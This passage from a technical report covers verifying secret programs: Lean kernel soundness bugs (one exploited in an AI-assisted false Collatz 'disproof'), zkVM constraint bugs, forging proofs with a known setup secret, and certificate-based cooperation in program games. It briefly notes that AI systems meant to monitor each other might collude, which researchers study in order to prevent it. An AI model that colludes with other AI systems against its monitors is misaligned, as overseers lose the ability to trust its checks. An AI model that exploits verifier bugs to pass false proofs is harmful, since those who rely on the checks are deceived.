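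Stérin found only less serious bugs, and no soundness errors, in the official kernel of Lean, another proof assistant. In July 2026, other people found two soundness errors in it. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That error let hostile code running in the same process as the kernel make it accept any theorem. Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted people, was not vulnerable.

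Comparator did not protect against the other bug, which Ramana Kumar used in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with a positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved this or found an exception. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

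The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels. Lean (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and invites anyone to submit another, because disagreement between kernels reveals bugs. But Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof contained an expression that exploited both bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

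Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and nanoda's developer had already fixed it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean (2026) advises anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update the independent kernel as well as the official one.

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent. Then only one accidentally flawed proof in a million gets past both. This calculation does not apply to a supplier who knows a bug in each kernel and writes a proof that exploits both. Another kernel still makes the supplier's task harder, if different people wrote it from scratch.

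People noticed the Collatz proof because it claimed to settle a famous open problem. The same is true of a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers came across the flaw behind it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The flaw was in a function that extracts substrings, and the kernel worked correctly. Lean can settle some claims by running compiled code, and a proof that does so also depends on the compiler and on functions like this one. A false proof that a document viewer never opens a connection would not have looked suspicious.

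A checker that has the formal proof can recheck it whenever someone repairs a kernel, and can refuse it if it relies on compiled code. If the supplier instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid formal proof, the checker can do neither without the supplier's cooperation. The formal proof stays secret, so the checker cannot run it through a second kernel, and the protocol includes the rules of one particular kernel. If those rules turn out to have a gap, the checker should ask for a new zero-knowledge proof that uses the corrected rules. It could also ask from the start for a zero-knowledge proof that two independently written kernels accept the formal proof.

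A proof about a program relies on the software that runs the program working correctly. Lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, for files under one gigabyte. A Claude agent ran it about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime system, on which every compiled Lean program depends. That error let a specially constructed input make the program write outside its memory, even though the proof was correct.

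### Bugs in zero-knowledge virtual machines

In a zkVM, the equations play the role of the kernel. If an equation is missing, a supplier can prove a run that never happened. Wen and colleagues give an example from OpenVM, where a program adds −1 to a register. The instruction stores −1 as the 12-bit number 4,095, which the zkVM splits into a and b such that a + 256b = 4,095. The correct values are a = 255 and b = 15, and b should never exceed 15. OpenVM's equations did not enforce this limit, and they computed the constant from a and b without comparing it with the actual instruction. A dishonest supplier could therefore choose b = 31, which would change the constant to 8,191, and the proof would still pass.

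Ordinary testing cannot find such a bug, because an honest run uses the right values, gives the right output and satisfies the equations. Wen and colleagues built a tool called BEAK that alters the record of a run and tests whether the altered record still satisfies the equations. A record contains millions of values, so random changes would almost never expose a bug. BEAK instead uses a list of 60 conditions that the equations must enforce, such as the correct treatment of division by zero, and changes values where one of these conditions applies.

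In tests on six widely used zkVMs, BEAK found 25 of 37 known bugs, compared with 5 for the best earlier tool. Of the 37 bugs, 28 allowed forged proofs, and BEAK found none of these 28 when the researchers switched off the parts that use the list. It also found 14 new bugs, which the developers have since fixed. If unknown bugs are about as easy to find as known ones, BEAK detects roughly two thirds of them, and about seven more remain in these systems. This estimate is rough because the unknown bugs may be harder to find.

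A forged proof leaves no evidence, because the checker receives only the proof, and the proof satisfies the equations. In 2018, a flaw was found in the proof system of Zcash, a cryptocurrency then worth about $1 billion in total. The flaw could have let someone create unlimited amounts of Zcash's private currency. A checker can reduce the risk by asking for proofs from two zkVMs with different designs, or by demanding the record itself for a few randomly chosen runs, if the supplier can tolerate disclosing those records.

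### Trusted setup

Even if the equations are right, a supplier can cheat if it knows a secret from the setup. The explicit scheme for zero-knowledge model checking compares polynomials at a single secret point, called τ. The setup publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, but not τ. This is enough to compute a commitment to any polynomial. For example, the commitment to 3 + 2x is g³ · (g^τ)², which equals g^(3 + 2τ). (The full scheme also adds randomness.)

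Suppose a supplier has committed to p(x) = x and wants to prove the false claim that p(2) = 0. A valid proof would need a polynomial q with x = (x − 2) · q(x), and none exists. But the check compares the two sides only at x = τ. To keep the numbers small, this example uses only remainders after division by 11. If the supplier knows that τ is 5, it needs only a number that gives 5 when multiplied by 3, and 9 works because 27 leaves the remainder 5. The supplier commits to 9, and the check passes. The same trick would let it falsely prove that a counter never gets stuck at 2. A supplier who does not know τ would have to guess it, which is infeasible with 255-bit numbers.

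Berrang and colleagues assume an honest setup and suggest a ceremony with many participants. Each participant multiplies the secret τ by a random number and then deletes that number. If three people choose 2, 4 and 9, τ is 72, which leaves the remainder 6. Participants can do this without seeing the secret. The one who chose 4 raises g^τ to the power 4, g^(τ²) to the power 16, and so on. Each participant also proves that they built on the previous person's result, so that the last one cannot start over with a secret they know.

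Reconstructing τ requires every participant's number, so the setup is safe if at least one participant deleted theirs. A checker who takes part in the ceremony can delete their own number and does not have to trust the others. Checkers who arrive later have to trust that at least one participant was honest, and they cannot confirm this from any proof made with the setup.

The symbolic scheme has no secret point. Like the hidden price, it needs public numbers whose relationship to each other nobody knows.

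### Hardness assumptions

All these protocols also assume that certain calculations are infeasible. Berrang and colleagues' explicit scheme relies on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is roughly that nobody can use the published powers to find a number c together with g^(1/(τ + c)). The symbolic scheme relies on the discrete logarithm problem. It also replaces the checker's random challenges with hashes, which is safe only if the supplier cannot steer the hashes. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and the main evidence for them is that many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

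An assumption that protects the supplier's secrecy has to hold for longer than one that protects the checker. If someone finds a fast method for discrete logarithms in 2040, they can forge new proofs, but a proof that the checker accepted in 2026 is still good evidence, as long as its date is certain. If the hiding of a program depends on a hardness assumption, however, anyone who stored the messages can read the program once the assumption fails. Pedersen commitments avoid this because their hiding needs no such assumption. A supplier whose program will be valuable for decades should ask for a protocol that hides the program without relying on a hardness assumption.

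### When the property is the wrong one

The failures so far have all been in the verification mechanism, meaning the software, hardware and mathematics that lead to acceptance or rejection. The mechanism also has a context, which is everything that makes its result useful to the checker. For the viewer, the context includes the belief that a letter can leave the machine only through a network connection that the viewer opens. Experts can inspect and test the mechanism, but the context is harder to test because it includes other programs, institutions and people's behavior.

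Two failures of cryptocurrency projects illustrate the difference. The DAO was a crowdfunded investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016, a few months after it started, attackers took about $50 million from it. In simplified form, the program handled a withdrawal in three steps:

1. Look up the investor's balance.
2. Send that amount.
3. Set the balance to zero.

On Ethereum, sending money to another program can start that program. The attackers' program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the fund reached step 3. With a balance of 10, it could collect 10 repeatedly.

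A proof might have prevented this. "Nobody withdraws more than they own" is a safety property, and the short trace "request, pay 10, request, pay 10" violates it. But someone would have had to write down the property and use a suitable model. If the model treats the payment and the balance change as a single step, the forbidden trace does not occur in it. Policy satisfaction then holds but model safety fails, so the checker would have accepted the faulty fund.

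Terra collapsed in 2022 although its code worked as written. Its currency UST was meant to be worth one dollar. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of another currency, LUNA, which the system created as needed. While people had confidence in LUNA, this kept UST close to a dollar, because traders could profit from any difference. When confidence fell, people rushed to exchange their UST. A thousand UST turned into 10 new LUNA when LUNA was priced at $100, but into 100,000 when it was priced at one cent. The new LUNA pushed the price down further. About $45 billion in market value disappeared within a week.

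Someone could have proved that the program always hands over LUNA worth one dollar at the current price, and this would have remained true throughout the crash. But investors cared about whether they could sell that LUNA for a dollar. No proof about the code alone could have established this, because it depends on buyers outside the program.

A proof could have established a conditional claim, for example that UST keeps its value as long as buyers are willing to absorb a certain amount of new LUNA per day. This would not have saved Terra, but investors would have known which assumption to examine. For any hidden program, if P depends on how people or other systems behave, the supplier should state the required behavior as an explicit condition, and the checker has to judge by other means whether it holds.

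The context can also change after the check. After the theft from the DAO, the Ethereum community altered the blockchain to return the investors' money, although the original program had no rule for this. Anyone who relied on the program's results being final would have been wrong, even with a good proof.

A property can also be too narrow. Besides the memory error in the runtime, the Claude agent found that certain inputs could make lean-zip's archive reader unusable. Nobody had stated or proved anything about the reader. The theorem about compression is also narrow. It does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so two functions that merely copy the data would satisfy it.

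The checker can look for such gaps without access to the program, because it has P. It can write down traces it would certainly reject, such as the viewer copying a letter to a public folder, and test whether P allows them. It can also test whether P allows the traces it needs, since a property that forbids them will make the supplier restrict the program or abandon the proof. Finally, it can work out the least a program could do and still satisfy P. For the viewer, that is never opening any file. Ideally, someone other than the author of P does this work.

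These tests find only the gaps that somebody thinks of. When the property is wrong, all the checks still pass while the harm occurs, so the first sign comes from outside the mechanism, such as a letter turning up in public or a price falling. If the program were public, outsiders might read it and spot the problem earlier, though they might also exploit it, as the DAO's attackers did. With a hidden program, the checker has to watch the results it cares about for as long as it relies on the program.

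### What each method requires and reveals

Every method in the table also depends on the right property and on a context that matches it. The last column lists what the supplier discloses in normal use.

| Method | What the checker has to trust | What the supplier reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | that later inputs resemble the test inputs, and that the same program runs later | outputs on the test inputs |
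| Model-carrying code | the search tool, the monitor and the operating system | the binary and the model |
| Proof-carrying code | the proof checker, its rules and the processor | the binary and the proof, including loop invariants |
| Hash with a reproducible build | the auditor, the compiler and the hash function | the source to the auditor, and a hash to everyone else |
| Remote attestation | the chip's maker, its firmware and whoever can touch the machine | the measurement |
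| Execution proof | the equations, the proof system and its hardness assumptions | the proved outputs and some information about the size of the run |
| Zero-knowledge model checking, explicit | the setup, the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption and a separate link to the running program | the list of possible states, the property and the certificate |
| Zero-knowledge model checking, symbolic | the discrete logarithm assumption, randomly chosen public numbers and a separate link to the running program | the property, the certificate and an upper limit on the number of commands |
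| Hidden mechanism with a proof of each outcome | the proof system, its hardness assumptions and the rules for formal proofs | the outcomes, and upper limits on the rule's length and running time |
| Secure multi-party computation | the protocol, and that the supplier entered the real program | whether the program has the property |

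## Deciding whether to cooperate on the strength of the check

A checker who accepts a certificate still has to decide whether to rely on the program. The decision is hardest when each side is both supplier and checker, because each program can react to the other and either side might gain by cheating. Game theorists model this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so in a single round two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and earn 1 each.

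### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the paper's example, two programmers decide whether to share their disk space, and each would prefer to use the other's without sharing their own. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

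Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so this is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz extended the idea to every game. Programs that compare texts and punish any difference can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1.

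Comparing texts is fragile because one extra comment in the code can make the programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool, since a program can contain the string a test looks for and still defect. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview about program equilibrium, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament where many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string that meant "I will cooperate with you".

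### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that that program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If the formal system it uses is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots also cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it seems that both could just as well defect. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of X would contain a proof that each of them cooperates, and by their code this would make both cooperate. The formal system can therefore prove "if X has a proof, then X is true". Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So a proof of X exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

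The theorem's proof uses a sentence Ψ that says "if Ψ has a proof, then X is true". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove that Ψ has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof of X. By assumption, X is true if it has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, then X is true, which is what Ψ says. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, so X is true.

Real programs cannot search forever, so Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply it to DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof of cooperation, and to CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a short enough proof of defection. If the limit on proof length is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other. Two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier,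 because the proof that they defect is self-fulfilling in the same way. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and academics about a program of this kind, and about 95% expected the search for a proof to fail.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and, in their formal system, turns every proof into a valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, so it must be the one that defects.

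Proof-based programs can cooperate even when written in different languages. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), they can also cooperate with programs that simulate their opponents. One such program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The chance of cooperating outright stops the two programs from simulating each other forever.

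Finding a proof by trying every possible text takes exponential time. But Critch and colleagues point out that the search ends at once if it happens to start with the right proof. A supplier can hand over the proof so the checker doesn't have to search for it.

### Replacing the code with a certificate

All these programs need the other program's code, which a supplier with a secret program will not provide. The supplier could instead provide a commitment and a certificate. A natural property to certify is "this program cooperates with anyone who presents a valid certificate of this same property". This definition refers to itself, so we need to check that it makes sense. The analysis below is original to this report.

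A similar definition without certificates, in which a program is nice if it cooperates with every nice program, leads to a contradiction. Consider a program that cooperates with every program except exact copies of itself. If it is nice, its copies are nice too, so it should cooperate with them, but it does not. If it is not nice, neither are its copies, so it cooperates with every nice program and is therefore nice.

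The definition works with certificates. Let V be a public checking tool that receives a commitment and a certificate. V accepts if the certificate proves that the committed program has property P, which is that the program cooperates whenever V accepts the other side's commitment and certificate. V's code therefore has to refer to V itself, which is possible because a standard programming technique lets a program reconstruct its own text. V only checks the steps of a proof and runs neither program, so it always finishes. Once V's code is fixed, P is an ordinary property of how a program responds to its inputs.

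The program that rejects its own copies no longer causes a contradiction. If it had a valid certificate, its copy could present the same certificate and the program would still defect against it, so the certified claim would be false. In a sound system, the program therefore has no valid certificate, and neither do its copies. It cooperates with everyone who has one, so it has property P, but nobody can certify this, which is an example of the general incompleteness of certificates.

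Let H be the program that runs V on whatever the other side presents, cooperates if V accepts, and defects otherwise. Proving that H has P is easy because H's code makes it cooperate whenever V accepts. The proof requires neither Löb's theorem nor any information about the other program. If two players both submit H, each can present a valid certificate, so both programs cooperate.

H is also safe if the certificates are sound. It cooperates only with programs that have P, and those programs cooperate with H because it presents a valid certificate. H defects against programs without a certificate, so a player who switches to one earns at most 1, while any certified program has to cooperate with H. It is therefore a program equilibrium for both players to submit H. As with the hidden pricing rule, a zero-knowledge proof can keep the program and the formal proof secret, though soundness then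 also depends on the cryptography.

This avoids Löb's theorem because H only has to establish that the other program follows a rule, and whether the rule applies depends on V's verdict, which anyone can compute. FairBot, by contrast, has to predict what the other program will do, which depends on what that program can prove about FairBot. The self-reference is now in V's code instead of the proof.

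The nearest published result is a lemma by James Payor, which Critch (2023) explains in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. It shows that a group will cooperate if verifying that it is trustworthy would be enough to make it cooperate. Here, "trustworthy" means that the group would cooperate if it could prove that it will. The proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem, according to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

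### Time limits, unconditional cooperators and rival standards

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to recognise well-meaning programs without certificates. The checking program edits the opponent's code so that every simulation of the checking program returns "cooperate", then looks for any way the opponent could still defect. The method fails when the checking program is run against a copy of itself, because the copy contains no simulation to edit and the analysis gets stuck. H avoids this problem because its supplier provides the proof.

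The method also approves a program that simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if the simulation takes longer. That program is meant to cooperate but may defect in the actual game. The same could happen with certificates if a program stopped running V after one second and defected. To prevent this, V should reject certificates that take too long to check, and P should require an answer by a deadline. A program that might run out of time then lacks P and cannot get a certificate.

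Property P also holds for programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's cooperation with such programs a flaw, because it could get a higher payoff by defecting. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators also weaken the certificate scheme if checking reduces a player's payoff. Players could avoid that loss by submitting a program that always cooperates, which would still get a certificate. Once enough players did this, uncertified cheats could profit. The stronger property "cooperates with holders of a valid certificate of this property and defects against everyone else" solves this problem, because H has it and a program that skips the check does not.

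The stronger property has a disadvantage if two groups use different checking tools, V₁ and V₂. With the original property, a program can cooperate with anyone that either tool accepts, get a certificate for each tool, and deal safely with both groups. With the stronger property, the same program can get neither certificate if each tool accepts some programs that the other rejects, because each group requires it to defect against programs that only the other group's tool accepts. The groups then become incompatible cliques again, unless they agree on a common tool.

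### How many errors the arrangement can tolerate

So far V has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that V passes a false certificate with probability e. The following calculations are also original. A cheat who defects against H earns 5 if the false certificate passes and 1 if it does not, for an average of 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

Honest players also suffer from errors. Suppose each true certificate fails with probability 10%, independently of the other. Both then pass with probability 81%, only one passes with probability 9% for each player, and both fail with probability 1%. An honest player earns

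0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

Cheating earns less than honest play as long as 1 + 4e is below 2.89, so e must be below about 0.47. If true certificates never failed, the limit would be 0.5. If half of them failed, honest players would earn 2.25 and the limit would fall to about 0.31.

In general, e must be below (h − d)/(t − d), where h is honest players' average payoff, d is the payoff when both defect, and t is the payoff for cheating successfully. The limit falls sharply if t is large.

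| Successful cheat | Both cooperate | Both defect | Victim of a cheat | Honest average | Limit on e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.89 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 101 | 3 | 1 | −100 | 2.53 | 0.015 |

In the last row, a cheat can steal 100 from the other side. If e is 0.1, cheats earn 11 on average and honest players earn 2.53. A deposit of 11, which players forfeit if their certificates fail, can restore the incentive to be honest by reducing the cheats' average to 1.1. Honest players sometimes lose the deposit too, but they still average 1.43, more than they would earn if both sides defected.

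The limit shows only whether cheating pays. Some suppliers may cheat even when it doesn't, so the checker may still be at risk. In the last row, with e at 0.1 and no deposit, the checker does better by defecting against everyone once more than about 13% of the other players are cheats. With e at 0.01, H remains worthwhile until about 60% of them are cheats.

Repeated attempts raise the effective error rate, so the checker should limit their number. If each false certificate has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven passes is 52%, which is above the limit for the first row. Errors also may not be random, because a supplier may know of a bug in V. The checker should therefore base e on how likely a cheat is to have found such a bug or a way to run a different program from the certified one. That probability may be much higher than the share of false certificates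 that passed in past tests.

### When a program has only partial information

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have some information about their opponents but cannot read all their code. Each program receives a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A fixed rule determines which belief a program receives for each opponent. The game is the one Tennenholtz studied if the belief always identifies the opponent exactly, and the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if the belief is the same for every opponent.

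Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of information do not help at all. They define an undetectable deviation as replacing a player's program with one that produces the same belief but takes any action the player wants. If each player can always do this, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, because each would gain by switching to defection while the other program receives the same belief and acts as before. Black-box tests have this weakness, so they deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction.

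Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight simple programs and the payoffs in the second row of the table above. Each program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level of caution. The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity is removed by a program's belief about its opponent, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They tested beliefs based on how similarly programs behave and beliefs based on how similar their code is.

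Cooperation appeared suddenly as beliefs removed more uncertainty. With behavioural beliefs and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the belief removed 47% of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became possible at 48%. Every simulated population in which successful programs spread then reached full cooperation. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 14% for behavioural beliefs and 7% for beliefs based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. At a few low levels of transparency, populations cycled without settling.

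These percentages apply to eight hand-picked programs. They also require an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes depend on an open problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in preventing cooperation, because AI systems that are supposed to monitor each other might collude instead.

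A disclosed model M can be treated as a belief of this kind. If model safety holds, M narrows the list to the programs whose traces it allows. The result about undetectable deviations shows which models are useful. Suppose M describes in detail how the program checks a certificate but allows it either to cooperate or to defect afterwards. The supplier can then choose a program that defects without departing from M, so M gives the checker no reason to cooperate. A much smaller model is enough if it allows only cooperation after a valid certificate.

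How much a model reveals about a program's identity is therefore a poor guide to how useful the model is. Six of the eight programs in the experiment cooperate with DUPOC, so a certificate that a program does so would rule out only two of them. It would still contain all the information DUPOC needs to decide whether to cooperate.

The caution rule can also fail against a supplier who chooses its program strategically. Suppose ten programs fit M and eight of them would cooperate. A checker who considers all ten equally likely and has a caution level of 0.8 will cooperate, but the supplier can submit one of the two that would defect. Against such a supplier, the checker should ask whether M excludes every program that defects.

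### When silence is a bad sign

A supplier can also decline to provide a certificate. In an argument economists call unravelling, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove what they know at no cost, buyers may be right to assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

Suppose a checker would pay 9, 6 or 3 for a program, depending on its quality, and all three qualities are equally common. If no supplier proves its program's quality, the checker pays the average, 6. The supplier of the best program can get 9 by proving its quality, so it does. The checker then knows that a program offered without proof is worth 6 or 3, and pays 4.5 for it. The middle supplier now gains by proving its program is worth 6. Only the worst program is still offered without proof, so the checker pays 3 for any program that lacks one.

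A large enough cost of disclosure can stop this process. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), unravelling fails only if some suppliers would do worse by paying for disclosure than by letting buyers assume the worst about them. If a certificate costs 4, for example, the middle supplier would keep only 2 after disclosing. It gets 3 by staying silent, even if the checker assumes the worst, so it doesn't disclose.

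When disclosing costs 2, the result depends on what the checker believes about silent suppliers. The middle supplier keeps 4 if it discloses, so it discloses if the checker would pay a silent supplier 3 and stays silent if the checker would pay 4.5. The checker's belief turns out to be correct in both cases. Since a proof can take a lot of expert work, a checker should estimate its cost before treating silence as evidence.

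Silence is also weaker evidence of low quality if some honest suppliers cannot produce a certificate. Suppose half the suppliers of each quality cannot. The best and middle suppliers who can produce one disclose it, and everyone else stays silent. The average value of a silent supplier's program is then 5.25, so a supplier whose program is worth 3 gains 2.25 from being grouped with better suppliers who cannot produce a certificate. The checker could reduce this gain by asking for certificates of properties that suppliers of good programs can usually prove.

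Other suppliers stay silent because the checker would use the information against them, just as the seller with the hidden price could use a buyer's reported value. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in such cases, people who can choose what to prove can achieve almost exactly the same results as if an intermediary controlled the information for them. But in some equilibria they do worse than if they could not prove anything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a sender can do as well by withholding evidence as by committing in advance to a disclosure rule.

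A supplier can no longer cite trade secrets as a reason for silence if a zero-knowledge proof would take little effort and reveal only that the property holds. Better proof systems therefore put more pressure on suppliers to disclose, including honest suppliers whose programs have no certificate.

### Disclosing only if the other side does

When both sides have secrets, each may be willing to disclose only if the other does too. Suppose a seller's cost is 4 and a buyer values the item at 6. If only the seller reveals its number, the buyer can offer barely more than 4. If the seller pretends its cost is 8, there is no sale and neither gains. They could avoid both outcomes if each submitted a program that reveals its number only to a program that does the same, and then trades at the midpoint. The price would be 5, and each would gain 1.

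DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study strategic commitments to disclose private information on such conditions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that their approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. A certificate could replace the code here too. Each side would prove that its program discloses its information to anyone with a valid certificate of the same rule, just as H cooperates with anyone who has one. They would exchange certificates before disclosing any private information. The certificate must also show that the disclosed information is true, for instance by linking it to signed accounts, because a program can follow the rule and still disclose a false number that its owner entered.

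Disclosure can also destroy cooperation. Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If both then become transparent, each may find a self-fulfilling proof that the other will defect, as two CUPODs do. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings should first adopt rules more like DUPOC's.

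### Certificates that make threats credible

The same tools that make promises believable can also support threats and unfair demands. Tennenholtz's theorem covers lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones. Suppose one player in the first Prisoner's Dilemma proves that its program cooperates 40% of the time with opponents that always cooperate, and always defects against everyone else. An opponent that always cooperates earns 1.2 on average, while any other opponent earns at most 1. The opponent therefore does better by giving in, even though the player who made the demand earns 4.2 on average.

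The danger is clearer in bargaining, for example when two sides must agree on how to divide 100 or both get nothing. One side proves that its program will refuse any deal that gives it less than 90. The other side now has to choose between 10 and nothing. Without the proof, it could have offered an even split and expected the first side to accept rather than lose everything. Each side therefore has a reason to make such a demand first, and if both do so before seeing the other's proof, the deal fails.

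One defence is to commit to accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If the other side accepts a share of 10 with probability 50%, demanding 90 earns an average of 45, which is less than the 50 from an even split. Any probability below 5/9 has this effect. The other side must be able to verify this rule before making its demand, because afterwards a rejection only punishes the demand and leaves both sides worse off. A certificate can help here too, by proving that the program's response depends on the size of an offer and not on any threat that comes with it.
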